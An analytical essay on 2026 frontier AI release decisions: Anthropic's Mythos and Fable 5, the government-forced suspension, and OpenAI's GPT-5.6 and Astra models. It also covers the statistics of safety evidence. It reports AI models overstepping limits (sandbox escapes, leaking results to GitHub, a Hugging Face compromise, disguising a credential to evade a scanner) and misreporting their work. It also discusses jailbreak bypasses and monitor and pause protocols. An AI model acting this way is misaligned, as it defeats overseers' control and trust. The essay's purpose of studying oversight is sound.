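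Anthropic gave access to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

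The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use for misuse, but its classifiers did not block anything, since defenders often need the same help as attackers. The main safeguard was therefore the choice of partners. In June the company announced access for about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and 9to5Mac (2026) reported that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting it.

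No written threshold required any of this. In a footnote, Anthropic states that its decision to withhold the model from general release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, it assessed catastrophic risks as still low, but said this involved "judgment calls" because many of the tests with clear scores had become too easy for the model. Late in its evaluation, the company also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

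A company should be free to be stricter than its own rules, since no policy can cover every danger. But outsiders could not predict the decision from the policy, and the company was equally free to reverse it. In late May, Anthropic said that models of this kind needed stronger cyber safeguards before general release, but it did not say how strong.

### How similar models reached the public

The public waited nine weeks, until June 9, when Anthropic released one new model in two forms, which it calls "configurations". Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had safeguards against risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the first Mythos-class model for general use.

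Fable 5's classifiers blocked dangerous requests, ambiguous ones and, as a margin of safety, many that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, and that the company had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before. The company also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Before the launch, the company, two governments' testers and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

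This is good evidence, and Anthropic could have asked for this kind of evidence in April. If it had written then that general release would follow a stated number of hours of expert attack without a universal jailbreak, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 met the condition. Without a stated condition, they had to trust that the company's view of the safeguards had not shifted with its interests. Fortune (2026) noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

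According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same underlying model, with Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted organisations. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access through verification programmes, which is fairer than waiting for an invitation.

### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

The US government had meanwhile begun to set up its own process for testing models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted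 partners, and to choose those partners with the government. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence or permit. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but sees it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing advanced models before release.

Ten days later, on June 12, well before the deadline for the new process, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access, Fortune (2026) reported. The ban included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, three days after launching them.

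Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify some software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. This account comes from the company whose product was off the market, but it is specific enough for others to test.

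Anthropic objected mainly to the standard that the order seemed to imply. It thinks that no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak, so recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop almost every new release. This argument is sound against a permanent ban but weaker against a short pause, since officials may need some days to find out how serious a bypass in a very capable model is. Anthropic had itself acted on an unproven danger when it released Claude Opus 4. But it had then added filters to a product that stayed on sale, whereas the government's order took away a model that, by Anthropic's count, served hundreds of millions of people.

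On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

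The government did not publish a criterion for either the withdrawal or the return. The deciding evidence might have been a 99% block rate or the promises. Other developers could not have learned from the episode which kind of bypass would lead to a ban or how good a repair would have to be. Anthropic wrote that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

### GPT-5.6: access customer by customer

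Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

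OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 versions, found flaws in the code of two web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own "under the conditions tested". OpenAI therefore placed it below the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The tests had not shown that the model was too dangerous to release, but OpenAI gave uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release, saying that no benchmark can capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

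OpenAI and the government thus agreed that caution was needed but not on who should apply it. The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved it. According to Axios, OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI accepted these approvals as the quickest route to a wide launch, but objected to making them the normal procedure because they kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

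During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the model. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI said the government supported a broader launch unless the extra testing raised concerns, but neither side said publicly what result would count as a concern. On July 7 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release on July 9, so the restricted stage lasted 13 days.

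Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The June order formally leaves that decision to companies. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than advice. If officials say that no restriction exists, they have no reason to publish the conditions for lifting it, and a company has nothing to appeal.

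### Who had to prove what

In each case, the evidence was incomplete and the developer bore most of the burden of proof. The cases differ in what the developer had to prove, who judged the proof, and what happened to users in the meantime.

| Case | Main uncertainty | Access in the meantime | What the developer had to show | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Whether it could significantly help novices make weapons | Everyone, with ASL-3 safeguards | That the model was far enough below a published threshold to need less protection | Anthropic |
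| Claude Mythos Preview | How much harm public access would do | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | That safeguards were strong enough, with no stated measure | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after June 12 | How serious a reported bypass was | Nobody at first | No published requirement | US government |
| GPT-5.6 | What the model could do beyond its tests | About 20 companies | That extra testing raised no concerns, which neither side defined | US government, though it denied having to give permission |

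Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 comes closest to the statistical rule in the worked example, where a model passes only if the unfavourable end of its range is within the limit. Anthropic published a threshold and treated an uncertain result as a reason for more protection. The weakness of this approach is that Anthropic also wrote the rule and could change it. By the time it assessed Mythos Preview, the company had stopped assigning models to safety levels and was putting less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out.

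An outside judge removes that conflict of interest, but only helps if it states its criteria. The government had access to classified information and no product to sell, which could make it a better judge than either company. But in June its process was unfinished, and it had recently been in a public dispute with one of the companies it was judging. Because the order makes the new cyber test classified, the public may not learn the threshold, even though the deadline for creating it has passed.

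### When restriction is worth it

One argument for precaution, as for a veto, is that a company can reverse a needless delay but cannot undo what attackers have already done or learned. Waiting for proof can also mean waiting until the harm happens, because the most convincing evidence that a model helps with catastrophic attacks would be an attack carried out with its help.

This does not justify every restriction, because restrictions differ enormously in cost. A precaution is worth taking if

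chance that the danger is real × harm the precaution would then prevent > cost of the precaution

Suppose a model, if dangerous, would do $10 billion of harm that a precaution could prevent. Filters that cost $20 million, counting both computing power and questions blocked by mistake, would be worth adding if the chance of danger exceeded 0.2%. Withholding the model from the public at a cost of $2 billion would be justified only if the chance exceeded 20%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one uncertain trial could justify ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 and would have been a poor reason to keep it off the market. They also suggest that the burden of proof should shift as measures get harsher. A developer should have to show that it can safely do without cheap safeguards, while anyone who wants a product recalled should have to say what the danger is.

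A restricted release also helps against cyberattacks, because it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software, and many of the partners maintain software that billions of people use. How much the restriction improved safety depends on how many of the flaws were repaired during the nine weeks and how soon attackers could get a similar model elsewhere. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Later the same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. A head start can therefore be short, and keeping a restriction after rivals have caught up protects far fewer people.

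### Who pays for the delay

The strongest objection comes from defenders outside the chosen group. A hospital or a small software firm faces the same attackers as JPMorganChase but had no access to Mythos Preview. The partners' repairs help such organisations when they use the partners' software, but don't fix flaws in their own systems. Fable 5's wide safety margin also hindered defenders after the public launch, since looking for weaknesses in one's own code resembles looking for them in someone else's. Independent researchers lose out too, because they have to rely on the few testers the developer or the government selects.

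Early access also gives the chosen customers a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing partly on its security. Each could use the best available model for weeks while many competitors could not. Anthropic had a sensible reason to start with large suppliers, because one repair to their software protects many people, but the same reasoning would favour the largest firms in every future release. The preview of GPT-5.6 raised another problem, because officials who approve customers one at a time, without published rules, can favour a company for reasons unrelated to security without outsiders being able to tell.

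Published criteria would answer part of this objection. An organisation could apply if it maintained widely used software or critical systems, met a stated security standard and accepted monitoring. Anthropic's later verification programmes are a step in this direction.

The conditions for ending a restriction matter just as much, but none of the restrictions on Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came with measurable ones. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and several Glasswing partners began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would probably score low on added ability. The companies drafting the scale would benefit from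 a lenient one, and they have not yet set the score that should stop a release. A government could adopt the four criteria and set its own limits.

Some of the evidence about safeguards will stay secret, since publishing a working bypass would help attackers, but a deadline can be published without that risk. Under the SAGE procedure described earlier, permission to release a model expires on a set date. A restriction could also expire, say after 30 days, unless whoever imposed it gave an independent reviewer new evidence that the danger remained. The developer would bear the burden of proof at the start, when least is known, and whoever wanted to extend the restriction would bear it afterwards.

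## GPT-6 Astra released and GPT-6.1 Astra withheld

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. It considered the model more dangerous in the wrong hands than any before it. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned replacement, which was more capable but had done worse on safety tests. In both cases OpenAI was reacting to trouble it had already had with models that only its own staff were using.

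### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in about May. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and the model then misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered.

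In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules instead and submitted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To reach GitHub, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it because other contestants had read the submission before OpenAI quickly closed it. Six later record-setting entries cited it.

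In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised an access credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. A safeguard that approves or blocks actions one at a time can miss a plan like this, because each step may look acceptable.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

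One of the missed actions was a command to end every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out and had no effect. Whether it counts as low severity depends on whether the scale measures what an action did or what it would have done if it had worked, and a developer needs to decide which before the replay.

OpenAI restored limited access, and by July 20 it had gone several weeks without seeing any serious circumvention of the safeguards. It did not say how many sessions this covered or what result it had required before letting staff use the model again. Still, the episode is good evidence for starting with a few monitored users, because they revealed faults that the tests had missed and OpenAI could pause the model before giving it to anyone else.

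In July OpenAI disclosed a more damaging internal incident, in which models escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concludes from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. At the time, the company did not monitor all training and testing that involved tools. Internal work is near the bottom of the ladder of exposure, but in this case it had weaker protection than the public products.

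Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers could not have caught this by examining a finished model shortly before launch, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for AI companies, wants outside evaluators to work inside those companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain business from this arrangement, but a test at release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier, whoever runs it.

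### From suspicion to a Critical rating

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, but the company's response to it delayed the model.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had found or decided | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Models had compromised Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| August 7 | It could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra | Paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
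| August 18 | It needed more evidence of alignment | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | New security and safety requirements were in place | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient | Announced a release with limits on advanced cyber work |
| September 3 | The model was ready for customers | Began the release and published the system card |

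OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the second of these steps the day after the company reached its conclusion. OpenAI added protections because it could not rule out a danger, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

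Three more weeks of testing settled the question of Astra's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

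A few successes like these can show that a model has an ability, so 20 cases were enough for this purpose. It takes thousands of cases to show that a model will almost never misuse the ability.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra had to pass alignment tests before the company's staff could use it. OpenAI then restricted the model for an initial period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. The overview does not give a pass mark for the tests or say how long the restricted period lasted.

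OpenAI also made pausing the default in doubtful cases. According to *Pacing model development*, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something worrying. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But the two periods together could last an hour, which is as long as the long-running model took to get out of its sandbox. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

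Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. It also reported that neither company was stopping development.

The process is an imperfect example of setting limits in advance. OpenAI's framework had not specified which safeguards a Critical model would need, so the company worked out its requirements while Astra was on hold and after seeing how capable it was. The new rules were stricter than the old ones and delayed the company's research at what it called great cost, so they were hardly an excuse to launch. But nobody outside the company could tell whether a different model would have faced the same rules.

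On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, while it was still testing them with a new wave of attacks. It had finished new rounds by the launch two days later. A late test can reveal things to repair, but it can block a launch only if the company is prepared to retract its announcement.

### The evidence on misuse

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell by nearly four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI did not give the number of requests in its announcement.

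That is a large improvement, but it gives only modest protection by itself. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success after two attempts against Sol and after eight against Astra. In practice the attempts are related, and OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring add protection. The system card therefore also reports tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, in which the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this measure too.

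The comparison with Sol also somewhat overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks covers cyberattacks, biology and violence, and other AI models designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI explains in the system card that it therefore expected those earlier models to do badly. To check that Astra had learned more than how to resist familiar attacks, the company took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

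Astra also became much better at resisting prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or document. It withstood 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23%. At those rates, about two of every 1,000 attacks would succeed, down from about 38.

### What "never" means without a sample size

To test what Astra would do on its own initiative, OpenAI added decoys to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. The decoys were parts of the surrounding security infrastructure that a model might attack instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, without the safeguards used in public products, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test and does not explain the difference.

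Another test began just after an automatic reviewer had rejected one of the model's actions. The model could stop or look for a safer way. It failed if it tried a similar command again or exploited a badly configured system to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never attempted to circumvent the reviewer, but does not make clear whether this also rules out retries.

The announcement does not give the number of tests for either result, so readers cannot calculate the upper confidence bound. They can only use the formula from the worked example to see what the bound would be for different numbers of tests.

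| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in 100,000 similar tasks, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 53,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 14,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 |
| 54,000 | 0.006% | 6 |

The four tests in the first row would have been enough to show that Astra was better than Sol. A model that attacked the decoys 56% of the time would have less than a 4% chance of avoiding them in all four. But avoiding them in all four would also be compatible with a model that attacked them half the time. A large difference between two models is therefore very weak evidence that the better one is below a ceiling.

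These tasks were chosen to elicit misbehavior, and ordinary customers will rarely set anything like them, so the rate in normal use should be far lower than any figure in the table. However, there may be only a few of the hardest tasks in one benchmark. If OpenAI ran each of them many times, those runs would provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks.

Anyone relying on a test built from a known incident also needs to know whether the company trained the model on something similar. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training and how the decoy test was related to training and to the Hugging Face incident. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to consider the clean results together with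 Astra's remaining failures, the signs that it recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring. This is correct, and it would have been more useful on launch day, when people were deciding how far to trust the model.

The largest test simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags, which the launch summary does not give. If Sol had 10 and Astra 5, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to Astra about 15% of the time. Such a split would very rarely arise by chance if the counts were 100 and 50.

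Sol was also a weak baseline. OpenAI had found that Sol's actions inside the company were seriously objectionable more often than those of the model before it, so halving Sol's rate may have done little more than undo that increase. Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol.

Together, the results are good evidence that Astra was safer than the model it replaced, at least on the same kinds of task. They do not show a failure rate low enough to support very wide use by the standard of the worked example. OpenAI did not claim such a rate, and relied on several safeguards at once.

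### Opening access in steps

OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to Astra on September 3, and all paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days. Most of them would not be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work, the ability that made Astra Critical. A small group of testers got access to that first, and vetted defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI notes that the results in its charts came from the configuration for defenders, not the ordinary one.

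Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI said it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. Only OpenAI can judge whether that condition has been met. A measurable version might, for example, require that testers complete a stated number of tasks with no more than a stated number of harmful actions, and that the filters wrongly block no more than a stated share of legitimate work.

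The time between release to the first organisations and release to all paying customers was too short to reveal much. A few days of use can expose a common fault, such as an agent that often deletes the wrong files, but probably not a rare one.

OpenAI partly made up for this with automatic monitoring. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools for a customer, and stop anything that looks unauthorised. The company warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. By launching anyway, OpenAI chose to let its uncertainty about safety inconvenience some customers, which seems reasonable when the alternative is a longer delay for everyone.

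### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed inside the company

By late September, OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was due in ChatGPT and Codex in October and could carry out more complex tasks with less human help. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

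OpenAI then cancelled the release. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) takes its title from a quoted explanation of the decision. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also says the model fell short of safety standards, citing The New York Times.

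The two faults are worse together, because a user can often undo an unauthorised action if the agent reports it, but loses that chance if the agent misreports its work. Both faults also matter more in a model that works for longer without help. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its instructions in each hour of work, the risk over a ten-hour task is about 1%, with nobody checking in between. The main improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra would therefore have increased the harm from its main defects. This is a stronger reason for a veto than there was for GPT-4o, whose gains in other subjects did not make its flattery more dangerous.

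Jain's public explanation of the decision does not establish who made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership makes such decisions, with oversight from the board. The framework sets no numerical limit for either of the two faults. Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of a standard, but they do not know what the standard was or by how much the model missed it.

Academics made the same complaint in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments for journalists. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by staying within scope, and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that people debated the decision at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should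 sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that one could not tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm.

The comparison with brakes is fair for a known fault, but lower scores on two tests might be due to chance. Suppose a company runs 20 independent alignment tests and counts a result as worse only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. A new model exactly as good as the old one would still have a 26% chance of looking worse on two or more tests. OpenAI has not said how many tests it ran or how large the differences were.

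Even so, withholding the model was probably right. A release would have put a less honest agent in charge of people's files and accounts if the regressions were real, while the delay only kept customers on GPT-6 Astra for a few more weeks if they were due to chance. The delay also did less harm than usual because a very capable model was already on sale.

OpenAI did release another 6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for it on October 26. The addendum's alignment sections cover whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews, leaves decoys alone, and avoids deceiving users. These subjects closely match the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

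### GPT-6.2 Astra and the November rules

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI again rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly when working as agents, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak at first, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and Mowshowitz reports that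 the UK's AI Security Institute found misaligned behaviour.

The omitted obstacles are the most interesting of these results. In September, Baronchelli had defined accurate reporting as telling users what a model really did, including any actions it could not complete. A model that leaves out an obstacle fails by that definition, for example if a coding agent says a program is finished without mentioning that it could not run one of the tests. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, yet a regression in reporting accuracy did not stop the release of GPT-6.2.

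OpenAI may have had good grounds for treating them differently. The later regression could have been smaller, or leaving something out could be less serious than inventing something. GPT-6.2 Astra also seems to have kept within its authorised tasks about as well as GPT-6 Astra did, so it had only one of the two faults. None of these explanations can be checked without knowing the size of each regression.

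The day after the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives some of the details. OpenAI now trains models in environments with no internet connection. If its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. The company can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

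Most of this addresses the summer's failures. An automatic stop removes the wait for a person to decide, at least for that one kind of breach. The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic system gives the instruction, so for other kinds of misbehaviour the total delay still depends on how soon monitoring detects the problem and how long people take to respond.

These containment rules are unusually specific, but OpenAI has been much less specific about how well a model must behave before it leaves containment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring developers to document their safety case before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, and in September it was still working on a framework for them.

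### Whether one rule explains the decisions

OpenAI would say that it releases a model when the safeguards are sufficient and the model's behaviour meets its standards, and that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra met these conditions while GPT-6.1 Astra did not. But this explanation would have fitted the opposite decisions equally well, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient. It is more useful to ask whether a rule that an outsider could apply would have led to the same three decisions.

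| Possible rule | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the previous model on any safety measure | Block, because it was harder to monitor | Block | Block, because it left out more obstacles |
| No worse on any alignment test by more than a set margin | Release | Block, if the regressions exceeded the margin | Release, if the regression was within it |
| Every failure rate below a fixed ceiling | Release, if below | Block, if above | Release, if below |
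| What OpenAI did | Released | Withheld | Released |

OpenAI's practice best fits a rule that lets a new model be worse than its predecessor by a set margin. OpenAI clearly doesn't follow the strictest rule, which would block a model for being worse at anything. That rule would be a poor one, since almost every new model is slightly worse at something. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, and the GPT-6.2 card does the same. The comparison also makes sense for customers, who would otherwise be using the predecessor.

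OpenAI may also have used a fixed ceiling, but if so, the ceiling must be recent. GPT-5.6 Sol had been on general sale since July, and it attacked decoys in about half of OpenAI's tests when run without its usual safeguards. Sol should have failed if OpenAI had applied a strict ceiling to that behaviour before the summer. OpenAI says it strengthened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face incident, so it may well have had a new ceiling by September.

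A margin without a ceiling lets small regressions add up over later versions, for example if each version omits a few more obstacles than the last.

Mowshowitz has a different objection, which would apply even to a published rule. GPT-6 Astra already seemed "pretty misaligned" to him, and he expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. If he is right about the tests, a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is probably less safe. OpenAI would then have to shrink the margin from one version to the next or give more weight to evidence from real use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

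Barez makes the related point that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the cause, so a developer needs evidence from elsewhere that the improvement holds. OpenAI has some such evidence for the long-running model, where it found that better results on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. But that was one model with a limited number of users inside one company, and OpenAI has published no similar check for whatever it changed between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

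Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thinks the answer is government-led regulation with enforceable boundaries. But in June the US government forced Fable 5 off the market without publishing a criterion, which suggests that an outside authority will not automatically be clearer than a company. Whoever applies the rule, a reader needs to know how many cases each launch-blocking test contained, how many the old and new models failed, and what limit the developer set beforehand to check it. OpenAI could publish these facts without revealing the test questions, so this would not help anyone train a model to pass.

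## Driverless taxis: release criteria tested against injuries on the road

Anyone can compare Waymo's rules for releasing its driverless taxi software with the injuries that followed. Companies that run driverless taxis in the United States must report their crashes to the government, and Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest service, also publishes its mileage. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI was right about its Astra models, because most of the harm a language model does leaves no public record.

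### Why a company cannot test for deaths first

American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. This calculation applies the rule of three from the worked example to miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

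Even a much safer car would often fail this test. A car with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death, and one with a fifth of the human rate would have a 55% chance. Strictly speaking, any major change to the software would also restart the count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies needed new ways to demonstrate safety and that regulations would have to adapt.

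Companies therefore combine several kinds of evidence. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads. Engineers can simulate a rare danger, such as a child running out from behind a van, thousands of times with small variations. They can test real brakes and sensors on a closed course without endangering the public. Driving on public roads exposes the cars to situations that nobody thought to simulate and lets engineers check the simulator's predictions.

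Waymo also used simulation to replay human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they provide no evidence about mistakes that only a computer would make, because the test covered only crashes that people had.

### From safety drivers to motorways

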